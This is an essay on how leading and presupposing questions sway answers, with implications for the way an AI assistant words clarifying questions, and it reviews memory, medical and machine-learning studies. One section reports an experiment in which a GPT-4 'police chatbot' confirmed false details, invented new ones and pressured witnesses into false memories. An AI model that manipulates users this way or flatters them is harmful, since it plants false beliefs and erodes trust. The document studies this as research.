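Neutral wording takes effort, which is worthwhile only if loaded wording changes many answers. An assistant could freely ask "You want a summary, right?" if the question misled one user in a hundred and saved the rest some time, but it would be a bad question if it misled one in three. Psychologists have measured such effects since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about events they had witnessed. Fewer experiments have asked people what they want at that moment, and the closest of these took place in doctors' offices.

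### Memory of a car crash

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students films of car accidents. After each film, the students described what they had seen and then estimated the cars' speed. Some were asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For the others, the question replaced "hit" with "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted". Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer* gives the average estimates as 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The average estimate was 9 miles per hour higher with "smashed" than with "contacted".

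A higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the verb changed a student's memory, because a student who can't decide between 30 and 40 may take the verb as a hint and say 40. The second experiment was designed to distinguish a changed memory from this kind of guess. One group of 50 people heard "smashed" in the question about speed, another 50 heard "hit", and a third 50 weren't asked about speed. A week later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but according to Themantic Education's *Key Study*, 16 people in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group that wasn't asked about speed. "Smashed" had apparently raised the share of wrong answers about the glass from 12 to 32 percent, but about two thirds of that group still answered correctly, and "hit" made almost no difference.

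Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect on speed. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, list several failures, including one from 1978, and some experiments that found the effect only in certain settings or age groups. They noticed that participants in the original study wrote a description before answering the question about speed, and that the published replications had left this step out. In experiments with 1,204 people in total, they restored the step for some participants and omitted it for others. Comparing "smashed" with "hit" made no significant difference to the speed estimates, with or without the description, and neither did comparing "smashed" with "contacted" when everyone wrote a description first.

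The participants understood what the verbs implied. When Holmes and colleagues asked them to imagine a friend describing some other accident, they took "smashed" to mean about 59 miles per hour and "contacted" about 18. But they didn't apply this to an accident they had watched themselves. Those who wrote longer descriptions were also less likely to show the expected effect, perhaps because they had a more detailed memory to rely on. The first sign of this, though, came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

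This is mildly encouraging for assistants. A verb like "smashed", much like "crisp" in "a crisp one-page summary", colours the question without stating anything false. People with good information of their own seem able to ignore such colouring, and a user who knows why they want a shorter report has good information. The failures provide less evidence about the broken glass, because Holmes and colleagues asked all their questions in one session. The failures also provide little evidence about presuppositions.

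### A chatbot that confirms wrong answers

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested presuppositions with an AI interviewer. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, had them play Pac-Man, and then assigned 50 people to each of four groups. The control group answered no questions at this stage. A second group filled in an online survey of 25 yes/no questions, five of them misleading. A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, and a fourth answered them in a chat where GPT-4 commented on each answer. The researchers told both chat groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

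One misleading question asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot, but answering "yes" or "no" would not correct the false detail about the car. The other four misleading questions mentioned a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie and a tattoo in the same way.

After a second break, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Five were directly about the false details, such as whether the participant had seen the robbers arrive by car. An answer on the "yes" side to any of these five counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 participants returned and answered the same questions again.

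| Condition | False memories out of five, same day | Same day, as a share | One week later, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier questions | 0.54 | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 1.08 | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with GPT-4 comments | 1.82 | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of answers, so 36.4 percent is not the share of people who were misled. On the first day, the scripted chatbot's misleading questions raised the error rate 16 percentage points above the control group's, and GPT-4's comments raised it almost 10 points more. Both differences were statistically significant. The chat format contributed little by itself, since the scripted chatbot and the survey didn't differ significantly.

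GPT-4 approved wrong answers because Chan and colleagues had instructed it to call an answer "in line with the evidence" if it matched either the truth or the false detail. If a participant contradicted the facts GPT-4 had been given, it could reply that the answer was "not consistent with what most people said". It often added details of its own. When one participant confirmed the camera, the chatbot called the answer correct, repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car there, and said that the footage might show their faces. By then the participant had seen the false car mentioned several times, in increasingly official-sounding terms.

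The chatbot applied pressure through disagreement as well as approval. When another participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this didn't match the records, that a tattoo was easy to miss, and that only a small percentage of people had noticed it. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo. Chan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they already believe. That fits the camera example, but in the tattoo example the chatbot contradicted the user. The extra 10 points could come from praise, contradiction, repetition or the invented details, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

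Some of the people who changed their answers may also have had good reason to. If a police system says its records show a tattoo, it makes sense to think there probably was one. The final questions asked what people had seen, but someone could answer yes because they now believed in the tattoo, without picturing it. The damage to police work is much the same either way, but the difference matters when judging how suggestible people are, because believing a false statement from an apparent authority isn't the same as giving in to a loaded question.

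The results were less clear a week later. The group that had received GPT-4's comments had about as many false memories as before, but the control group's had nearly doubled. The GPT-4 group still differed significantly from the control group, but no longer from the survey or scripted chatbot groups. It remained more confident in its false memories than the control and scripted chatbot groups. The extra effect of the comments may therefore have lasted mainly in people's confidence, though with groups of about 50, a lasting difference of 8 points in the number of errors could easily fail to reach significance.

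The first round of final questions may have caused the control group's increase. Nobody had asked these people misleading questions, but that round had asked them whether they saw a car, a knife and a tattoo. A week later, some of them may have remembered these details but forgotten that they came from the questionnaire. If so, even a plainly worded question can add a detail to someone's memory.

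The chatbot used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A newer model might write more convincing confirmations, but it might also refuse to endorse false statements. Either way, the experiment shows how a chatbot told to mislead people can affect their answers, but not how often an ordinary assistant misleads them.

### "Something else" and "anything else"

Patients who see a doctor about one problem often have another that they would like to mention. Their situation is much closer to that of an assistant's user, because the doctor is asking what they want now. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, worked with 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania, and with 224 of their patients. Before the visit, each patient listed their concerns in a survey. The doctors saw four patients in their usual way.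 The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one of two questions to ask later patients, once they had explained their main problem:

- "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?"
- "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?"

"Anything else?" and "something else?" are both yes/no questions that suggest no particular concern, but the first seems to invite a no slightly more, and the second a yes. This is because English speakers mostly use "any" in negative sentences, such as "I don't have any pain", and "some" in positive ones, such as "I have some pain".

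*Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary of the research, reports that among patients who had written down more than one concern shortly before, 90 percent said yes when the question used "something" and 53 percent when it used "anything". Nearly half of those who heard "anything" therefore didn't say yes, even though it was the accurate answer. In the doctors' usual visits, 37 percent of patients with several concerns left with at least one unaddressed. Using "something" eliminated 78 percent of such cases, while the results for "anything" were not significantly better than those of the usual visits.

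Heritage and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.154 for "something", meaning that the odds of leaving with an unmet concern fell to 0.154 times their former value. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so if 37 percent of patients leave with an unmet concern, the odds are 0.37 / 0.63, or about 0.59. Multiplying by 0.154 gives odds of 0.09, or about 8 percent of patients. On these figures, the word "something" helped roughly 29 in every 100 patients who had more than one concern.

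"Something else?" is phrased to get a yes, but it doesn't steer patients toward a particular concern, because they still have to say what the concern is. Nor did it lead patients to raise more concerns that they hadn't listed beforehand, which suggests they weren't inventing problems to satisfy the doctor. "Would you like a one-page summary?" is different because the assistant has already suggested the answer, and the user only has to agree. An assistant that copied the doctors would ask "Is there something else the short version needs to do?" and let the user supply the content.

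The experiment also complicates the advice on neutral wording. Cairns-Lee and colleagues gave "is there anything else about that?" as an example of a closed question that doesn't lead, and textbooks recommended similar wording to doctors. On this evidence, the wording slightly discourages people from saying more. Careful interviewers may not notice, because nothing looks wrong when someone has nothing to add.

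The numbers are small, however. If each of the two questions went to about 70 patients and 40 percent of those had more than one concern, each percentage depends on fewer than 30 people. A larger experiment in Britain did not find the difference. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, recruited 21 doctors and 320 patients. Some doctors asked about "any other concerns", some asked about "some other concerns", and a control group consulted as usual. Patients discussed a similar number of concerns in all three groups.

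But there was little room for improvement, since only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising a concern they had planned to raise: three from the control group, four who heard "some" and two who heard "any". In visits where doctors hadn't yet received the training, or never did, about half the patients brought up a further issue without being asked. Leydon and colleagues designed the trial to find out whether a bigger one was practical, so they reported only descriptive figures. Their result doesn't refute the American one, but it suggests that "any" does most harm where people wait for permission to speak, and that the doctor's choice of word matters much less where patients raise things themselves.

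A question can also discourage a whole class of answers. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, analysed 144 recorded visits and found that doctors' questions about further concerns steered patients away from raising problems a doctor had already diagnosed. Patients apparently took the question to be about new problems. Something similar could happen when an assistant asks "Anything else to change?" after a conversation about wording. A user who also wants the appendix removed may think the question is only about wording.

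### How readily people agree

Acquiescence is hard to measure from a single question, because a "yes" may be sincere. Survey researchers can instead give one group a statement and a similar group its opposite. Suppose 60 percent of the first group agree that reports should be short and 55 percent of the second agree that reports should be long. Agreement with opposite statements should total no more than 100 percent, so at least 15 percentage points of this agreement are excess. An assistant can't run the same check on one user, because the user's first answer may affect their answer to the opposite question.

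Experiments on false memories provide another check on how often people say yes just to be agreeable, because the correct answer is known to be no. In Loftus and Palmer's experiment, 12 percent of the group that wasn't asked about speed said they had seen broken glass. In Chan and colleagues' control group, 10.8 percent of first-day answers about false details were on the "yes" side. These figures include honest mistakes and guesses, so agreeableness can't explain more than about one answer in nine among these participants. The misleading questions and confirmations given to other groups had a much larger effect than this tendency to agree.

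People accept more suggestions as the pressure on them increases. The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which the psychologist Gísli Guðjónsson created in 1983, measures this in two steps. An interviewer reads out a short story and asks twenty questions about it, fifteen of them suggestive. The number of suggestions a person accepts is called "yield". The interviewer then says that the person has made mistakes and asks the questions again, and the number of answers that change is called "shift". In a sample of 195 people, the average yield rose from 4.9 out of 15 (about a third) to 6.9 (46 percent) after the criticism.

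Yield and shift are only weakly related, so people who readily accept a suggestion aren't necessarily those who back down when challenged. For example, young offenders changed more answers after criticism than adult offenders with similar intelligence and memory, but accepted no more of the initial suggestions. People with intellectual disabilities tend to have high scores, partly because they have trouble remembering the story. They were much less suggestible when researchers asked them about personally important events instead.

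People are therefore harder to mislead when they remember the matter well or have a stake in it. Chan and colleagues also found that people formed more false memories if they had used chatbots less, knew more about AI in general, or were more interested in crime investigations. Age, gender and education made no significant difference. The first two results could be explained by people knowing about AI without having seen a chatbot be confidently wrong. But the analysis included seventeen variables and 200 participants, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

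### Whether the results apply to a user's request

Leading questions are probably less dangerous to a user who knows what they want than memory experiments suggest. A witness can't watch the robbery again, so if a question adds a car to their memory, they have nothing to compare it with. The user with the forty-page report can compare a question with the report, the board and their reason for writing to the assistant. They can also object before the assistant acts, and they can see from the result what it understood.

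GPT-4's most effective remarks would also make little sense in a conversation about intent. A police chatbot can claim to have records of a tattoo, because a robbery leaves evidence that the witness hasn't seen. But if an assistant told users that their wish to keep the appendix was "not in line with the evidence", most would find it absurd, and the few who didn't would have a reason to ask what evidence it meant.

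An assistant can claim to know what is good for the user, though. "Most people sending a report to a board want a one-page summary" works much like "not consistent with what most people said". It makes a different preference look unusual without rejecting it, and a user who thinks the assistant knows more about boards may give way. Sometimes they should, because the assistant may be right. But it's a problem if the assistant has no such knowledge and is only phrasing the question that way out of habit. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, people who rated the AI as more trustworthy didn't form significantly more false memories. This is some evidence against the simple view that people who trust an AI more are more easily led by it, although trust rated afterwards is a poor measure of deference at the time.

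The doctors' experiment is harder to dismiss, because its patients did know their present concerns and had just written them down. Many still didn't mention all of them. They presumably remembered the second problem and still cared about it, but they may have taken the question as a sign that the visit was nearly over, or felt that a busy doctor had heard enough. A user has less reason to hold back from an assistant that will read another message at any time. But users are often in a hurry, and "Anything else, or shall I start?" makes it easy to leave out the budget tables.

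The risk from a badly phrased question therefore depends on whether the user has already decided what they want. If a user has firmly decided to keep the tables, a presupposition in the question is unlikely to change their mind, but bad phrasing may keep them from saying what they want. The assistant can repair most of this damage by inviting further requirements and showing its work. If the user hasn't decided, the percentages from memory research may be closer to the real effect of wording, but they are still a guess because a half-formed wish differs from a faded memory.

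None of the published figures can serve as an estimate of how many users a leading question misleads, but they do support a rough ranking of which wording problems matter most. A single loaded word is the least worrying, because its best-known effect has failed to replicate. Presuppositions are more worrying, especially if the system then confirms them. Questions that discourage people from speaking deserve more attention than they get, because the evidence comes from real requests for help, although the British trial leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

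### An experiment that would settle it

A convincing experiment would combine the doctors' survey before the visit with Chan and colleagues' separate conditions. Participants would bring a real document of their own that needs shortening. Before seeing the assistant, they would privately write down what they wanted and how sure they were. The assistant would then ask one of several questions, chosen at random:

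1. a neutral question about what the short version is for
2. a question that presupposes a summary
3. the same presupposing question, followed by approval of whatever the user says
4. a version of each that presents the assistant as a specialist in reports for boards

A further group would receive no question and state their wishes a second time, because people change their minds unprompted, much as the control group's errors about the robbery increased within a week. The main measure would be how much more often the final request differs from the one written beforehand among participants who were asked a question than in this group. Comparing the specialist with the ordinary assistant would test whether people defer to expertise, and comparing sure and unsure participants would test whether a firm intent makes people harder to lead.

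Writing down an intent could make it firmer, as the longer accident descriptions may have done for memory. To check for this, the researchers would have half the participants skip writing down their intent. They couldn't tell which of these people had changed their minds, but random assignment would still let them compare groups. If 30 percent ended up with a summary after the neutral question and 50 percent after the presupposing one, the presupposing wording would have led to about 20 more summaries per 100 people.

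Such an experiment needs more people than most of those above. To detect a rise in departures from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of success, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

participants. If 10 percent of people depart from their written intent after a neutral question and 20 percent after a leading one, *n* is about 200 per group. If the leading question raises the figure only to 15 percent, *n* is about 680. An effect of that smaller size would still matter to a company whose assistant asks millions of questions a day, but 50 people per group would probably miss it.

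The researchers should also ask participants about the document a few weeks later, after they have used it, since some will have changed their minds for good reasons.

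## What a leading question does to the system's conclusions

The damage from a false "yes" to a leading question depends on what the system concludes from it. A system that takes every "yes" literally will write the wrong document and have no reason to check. One that allows for some false agreement may write the same document, but it can estimate how likely it is to be wrong and check before doing anything consequential. Probability theory can quantify this difference, and several recent methods for choosing clarifying questions use it.

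### Bayesian updating and expected information gain

A system that is unsure what the user means can give each possible intent a probability and revise these probabilities when the user answers. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. Let *p*(*i*) be the probability of intent *i* before the question, and *p*(*a* | *i*, *q*) the chance that a user with that intent gives answer *a* to question *q*. After the answer, the probability of the intent is

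*p*(*i* | *a*, *q*) = *p*(*i*) · *p*(*a* | *i*, *q*) / Σⱼ *p*(*j*) · *p*(*a* | *j*, *q*)

The system multiplies each intent's probability by the chance that a user with that intent would give this answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. An answer is strong evidence for an intent only if users who want something else would rarely give it. The wording of the question matters because it can change how often those users say yes.

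Expected information gain is how much a question is expected to reduce the system's uncertainty about the intent. With *H* for entropy, the measure that Zhang and Choi applied to simulated answers, and *I* for the unknown intent, the formula is

EIG(*q*) = *H*(*I*) − Σₐ *p*(*a* | *q*) · *H*(*I* | *a*, *q*)

The system calculates how uncertain it would be after each possible answer, takes the average, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts it from its current uncertainty. If two intents are equally likely, learning which one is right gives the system one bit of information.

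If every answer is true, a yes/no question yields the most information when half the answers are "yes". *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a game in which a language model must find one abstract among many with as few yes/no questions as possible, ten for 1,024 abstracts. The share of "yes" answers was the best single predictor of success. For Kimi K3, 49 percent of answers were "yes", which yields almost exactly one bit per question, and it won 82 percent of its games. For GLM-5.3, the share was 44 percent, and it won 66 percent. An opening question that fits only a fifth of the abstracts yields about a quarter less information than is possible.

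If a system updates its beliefs correctly, asking a question won't make it less certain on average. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) includes this result for AI agents that search for documents, but notes that a misleading document can still make an agent less certain. A false "yes" to a clarifying question is more dangerous because it makes the system more certain of something untrue.

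### The forty-page report in numbers

In this invented example, 50 percent of users who write "Make this report shorter" want a summary, 30 percent want tighter wording, and 20 percent want the appendix removed. The system asks, "You want a summary, right?" Everyone who wants a summary says yes, and so do 30 percent of the other users.

Out of 100 users, 50 want a summary and say yes, and 15 of the other 50 say yes out of acquiescence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a user who says yes wants a summary is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77 percent. A "no" is more reliable, because only users who don't want a summary say it. After a "no", there is a 60 percent chance that the user wants tighter wording and a 40 percent chance that the user wants the appendix removed.

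A system that ignores acquiescence treats the "yes" as certain and gives 15 users in 100 a summary they didn't want. Because half of users want a summary, it also expects the answer to provide a full bit of information. The uncertainty about which answer will come is 0.93 bits, but 0.44 bits of that come from acquiescence, so the system gains only about 0.49 bits.

The literal system's beliefs also drift towards its own suggestion. It starts out 50 percent confident that the user wants a summary and ends up certain of it in 65 conversations out of 100, so its average confidence rises to 65 percent. Under correct updating, the average has to stay at 50 percent, because a system that can predict that answers will raise its confidence on average should already be more confident. Developers could test for this drift by checking whether users say yes to a suggestion more often than the system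 predicted. If they do, either its initial probabilities were wrong or some of the answers are false.

Suppose the system had guessed that the user wanted tighter wording and asked, "You want to keep all the content, right?" Only 30 of the 100 users want that, but 30 percent of the other 70 also say yes, so 51 users say yes in total.

| Question | Say yes | Mean it, among those who say yes | Gain if every answer were true | Real gain |
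|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You want a summary, right?" | 65% | 77% | 1.00 bits | 0.49 bits |
| "You want to keep all the content, right?" | 51% | 59% | 0.88 bits | 0.38 bits |

The literal system would write 65 summaries after the question about a summary, and 51 tightened texts after the question about content, 15 of them for people who wanted a summary. The users are the same in both cases, so the system's conclusion depends partly on its first guess. The share of "yes" answers is also a poor guide here, because 21 of the 51 "yes" answers to the question about content are false, even though a 51 percent share looks almost ideal.

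People confirm their own guesses in the same way. Zuckerman and colleagues (1995), in *Hypothesis Confirmation*, point out that people testing an idea about someone tend to ask about features that fit the idea, and the people they question tend to say yes. Together, these tendencies support whatever the questioner already believed, even if the questioner doesn't want to be proved right. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better understood as a general habit of testing the cases where one expects a "yes". In the example, asking about the most likely intent is the better of the two choices, since it gains 0.49 bits instead of 0.38, and the mistake is to take the answer literally afterwards.

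### When an open question does better

Before it asks, the system has about 1.49 bits of uncertainty, and a clear reply to an open question removes all of it. Suppose users reply to "What do you need the shorter version for?" either clearly enough to identify the version they want or with something useless, such as "I just want it shorter". If a share *c* of the replies is clear, the system gains 1.49*c* bits on average. This is more than it gains from "You want a summary, right?" once a third of the replies are clear.

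An open question needs a larger share of clear replies to match the leading question if success means producing the right document. With no question, the system writes a summary for everyone and is right for 50 users in 100. After the leading question, it writes a summary for users who say yes and tightens the text for those who say no, so it is right for 50 + 21 = 71 users. After an open question, it produces the right document for everyone who replies clearly and for half of the rest, so about 42 percent must reply clearly to match 71. But the leading question leaves all 20 users who want the appendix removed with the wrong document unless the system asks them something else, while an open question gets some of them the right one even if few users reply clearly.

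This model leaves out a lot:

- Some users who want a summary might say no, for instance because "right?" annoys them.
- The rate of 30 percent would vary with the wording, the user and how firmly they know what they want.
- A hesitant "I suppose so" carries less weight than "Yes, exactly", and many replies to an open question are only partly clear.
- Some users want a version that isn't among the three.

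The model also assumes that the question doesn't change what the user wants. If it does, no adjustment for false agreement will recover what the user wanted before.

### Asking when the answer would improve the result

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* introduces a method called REVOIR, which values a question by how much the answer should improve the final result, rather than by how much uncertainty it removes. For ambiguous factual questions, it works as follows:

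1. A language model proposes five possible intents and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. The model writes five candidate questions and simulates the reply that a user with each intent would give.
3. After each simulated reply, it revises the weights, writes the answer it would then give, and scores how well that answer serves the possible intents.
4. It asks the best question only if the expected score, minus the cost to the user of reading and replying, is higher than the score for answering at once.

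REVOIR avoids questions that reduce uncertainty without changing what the system would do. The researchers compared it with a version that maximized information gain but was otherwise the same. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version and another uncertainty-based method came close to REVOIR's score for correct answers but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, where an agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

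REVOIR's formula can account for how a question's wording sways the reply, because it bases the chance of each reply on both the question and the intent. The experiments did not model this influence. One prompt tells the model that simulates replies to answer only from the intent it has been given, and a second prompt scores how consistent the real reply is with each possible intent. A "yes" to "You want a summary, right?" contradicts a wish for tighter wording, so that intent would probably get a score near zero, as it does in the literal system.

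For the forty-page report, either leading question would raise the number of right documents from 50 to 80 in 100 if every answer were true. With 30 percent acquiescence, the question about a summary would raise it only to 71, and the one about content only to 65. A system that treats every answer as true would rate the two questions as equally useful and overestimate both.

The researchers tested REVOIR with an inattentive simulated user who replied to a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR hadn't been told to expect this, but still gave the most correct answers when it had only one chance to answer. The result is useful evidence about the kind of reply that makes an open question fail, but weaker evidence about acquiescence, because a dismissal leaves the system uncertain while a false "yes" misleads it.

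REVOIR also asks fewer questions when the user can correct its answer afterwards. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B and the most generous limits on message length, it went from 5.6 questions per conversation to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. That saves effort if users notice mistakes. In a pilot study, people played the user and judged whether the final answers would have satisfied them. They accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and six of those 10 conflicted with the intent they were assigned. The sample is small, but the results suggest that real users would accept some errors that the simulated user corrects.

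### Rewarding a question for revealing the goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used information gain to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. The agent handles shop orders and flight bookings with software tools. After each tool call, the small model decides whether to ask the user something. Its reward is

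*R* = log *p*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *p*(goal | conversation)

averaged over the words and word fragments that make up the goal. The goal is the true one, which the researchers know and the agent doesn't. A question earns a positive reward if the answer makes the true goal easier to predict, and staying silent earns zero.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes and pay with a gift card. Asking them to confirm the size and colour they had already given scored −0.05, because the answer gave no new information. Asking how they wanted to pay scored 0.65, meaning each part of the true goal became almost twice as probable on average.

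After training, the model asked fewer and better questions. With one agent, the untrained model asked 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, from 15.4 percent without questions to 14.9 percent. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task and raised the rate to 17.8 percent. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. The test set had 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks, so a single airline task could change the airline score by two percentage points.

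This reward would discourage leading questions if the users in training could be led. When a user who wants tighter wording says yes to "You want a summary, right?", the correctly calculated probability of their true intent falls from 30 to about 14 percent, a loss of 1.1 bits. Averaged over all 100 users, the net gain is the same 0.49 bits as before. But the simulated user in training answers from a fixed goal, so it has no tendency to agree falsely and the loss would rarely occur. The derivation also assumes that the user's intent is fixed before the question.

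The training may even have discouraged good open questions. At first, the simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed more of its goal when asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the model learned to ask such questions repeatedly. Deng and colleagues then instructed the simulated user to answer vague questions with "No, that's all" or a request to be more specific. This stopped the repeated questions, but it also taught the model that inviting users to say more yields no information. The doctors who asked patients whether there was something else did learn more from them.

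Comparing the system's beliefs with the true goal is still a safeguard that methods rewarding only certainty lack. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer a request and measures the entropy of their answers. It then adds a clarifying question and a simulated reply, has the models answer again, and chooses the question that lowers the entropy most. Suppose the models first split 50, 30 and 20 percent over how to shorten the report. If the simulated user said yes to "You want a summary, right?", all of them would probably write a summary, and the entropy would fall by the full 1.49 bits whether or not the "yes" was true.

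### Relevance and whether the user can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) start from the problem that software developers often describe a fault without the details a programming agent needs, but can't answer many of the questions the agent might ask. When the researchers removed information from real fault reports, an agent's success rate on 700 of them fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Of the types of information they compared, error messages and similar details had the strongest estimated association with success, although the ranking was very uncertain.

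The result was CLARITI, a question-writing model with 8 billion parameters. Training rewarded it equally for four things: avoiding questions that the report already answers, avoiding generic questions, asking what the user can answer, and asking about the types of information most associated with success. A question counted as answerable if the original, complete report contained the answer. Most users can say which Python version they use, for example, but they are unlikely to know the middleware execution order.

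| Questions from | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without the reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| No one, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved three more of the 250 tasks than GPT-5, so the more convincing result is that it asked fewer questions. The reward for answerability made the largest difference. Without it, asking questions was hardly better than asking none, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to useless material cluttering the agent's instructions.

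CLARITI's approach suits questions about facts. It assumes a question gets either the right information or none, so it doesn't model how wording can influence the answer. The simulated user takes its answers from the complete fault report, so "The error is a timeout, right?" would get the correct error just as reliably as "What is the error?" A real developer with the message on the screen might also correct a wrong guess, but one who only half remembers the fault might agree with it. Answerability is also harder to judge when the question is about what the user wants, because there is no complete document to check it against. Almost anyone can answer "You want a summary, right?", so being easy to answer doesn't show that a question isn't leading.

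### Modelling the pull

The most direct fix is to include acquiescence in *p*(*a* | *i*, *q*), as in the worked example. A system given the acquiescence rate of 30 percent will assign a 77 percent probability that a "yes" is correct.

The adjustment has to match the kind of error. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), which tests agents on a version of the game Battleship, assumes that any answer may be wrong with the same probability *ε*. If *p* is the chance that the true answer is yes, the expected information gain is *H*(*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*p*) − *H*(*ε*). This assumption is reasonable for a player who misreads the board, but acquiescence turns "no" into "yes" and hardly ever the reverse. In the example, 15 answers in 100 are false. A system that set *ε* to 0.15 would be 85 percent confident in either answer, although it should be 77 percent confident in a "yes" and certain of a "no".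 It would also treat asking whether the user wants a summary as equivalent to asking whether they want something longer.

Assigning the same error rate to every question doesn't help the system choose between them either. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing pupils' misconceptions about algebra, proves a version of this. If every question fully separates the possible misconceptions and has the same rate of random error, all the questions have the same expected information gain. To prefer a neutral question to a leading one, the system needs to assign the leading one a higher error rate.

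*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It describes a system that recommends investments and uses a different model of the answers for each type of question, including comparisons, rules and free text. Choosing by expected information gain can favour types of question that look informative but rarely are, so the system also considers how well its recent questions worked. But it chooses a question in outline, and a language model words it afterwards. The system therefore estimates the question's value before the wording exists, and the estimate can't reflect leading phrasing such as a final "right?"

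The main difficulty in modelling a leading question's effect is finding the acquiescence rate, the share of users who say yes to a suggestion that doesn't match what they want. A developer could adapt the check survey researchers do with opposite statements. Suppose 65 percent of one group said yes to "You want a summary, right?" and 65 percent of a similar group said yes to "You want something longer than a summary, right?" The two figures add up to 130 percent, and the 30 points above 100 give an acquiescence rate of 30 percent. This assumes that both questions lead users equally strongly and that everyone who agrees with the suggestion says so. The true share who want a summary is then (0.65 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or 50 percent. This method requires many users for each wording, which a system that writes new questions in every conversation doesn't have.

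Published measurements of acquiescence vary too much to give a general rate, and the reliability of a "yes" depends on which rate the system assumes. A "yes" to the question about a summary would be 91 percent reliable at a rate of 10 percent, but only 63 percent reliable at 60 percent. The rate may also differ between people. Posten, for example, proposes that people who habitually trust others say yes more readily. If so, using an average rate would make the system too sceptical of some users and too trusting of others.

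Even a perfect estimate doesn't restore the lost information. In the example, a summary is still the best guess after a "yes", so the adjusted system writes the same document as the literal one unless it checks. Only strong acquiescence changes the best guess. If more than 60 percent of the users who want something else said yes to "You want to keep all the content, right?", a summary would be more likely than tighter wording even after a "yes".

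### Asking again in the opposite direction

A system can also ask the same user both questions. After "You want a summary, right?", it asks, "You'd rather have something longer than a summary, right?" Each user agrees truthfully with one of the two suggestions and has a 30 percent chance of agreeing falsely with the other. Of 100 users, 70 would then give consistent answers, all of them true, and 30 would say yes to both questions. The system would gain 0.70 bits from the two questions, compared with 0.49 from one.

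The second question has to propose the alternative in positive terms, because a "yes" to a negative question, such as "Don't you want a summary?", can mean either agreement or disagreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out this ambiguity in criticizing an earlier test of language models.

Reversing the question adds a turn for every user, and the 30 who say yes twice still haven't indicated which version they want. A user who has just agreed to a summary may also think the system wasn't paying attention. The more serious risk is that the 15 who agreed to a summary they didn't want will reject something longer to appear consistent. They would then seem to have confirmed the summary twice, and the system would become certain that they want one.

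### Treating a bare "yes" as weak evidence

The simplest fix, which doesn't require an exact rate, is for the system to give little weight to a "yes" that only accepts its own suggestion and more to a reply that adds information. Someone who wanted tighter wording would be unlikely to write "Yes, one page, so the board can read it before the vote." After a bare "yes", the system can ask what the summary has to include, or state its assumption at the top of the draft and name the alternatives.

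These checks delay people who meant what they said. In the example, 65 users say yes and 50 of them do want a summary, so the system makes more than four checks for every mistake it could catch. That is too many if each check is another question, but a line above the draft takes only a few seconds to read. Asking another question is still worth the delay before an action that can't be undone.

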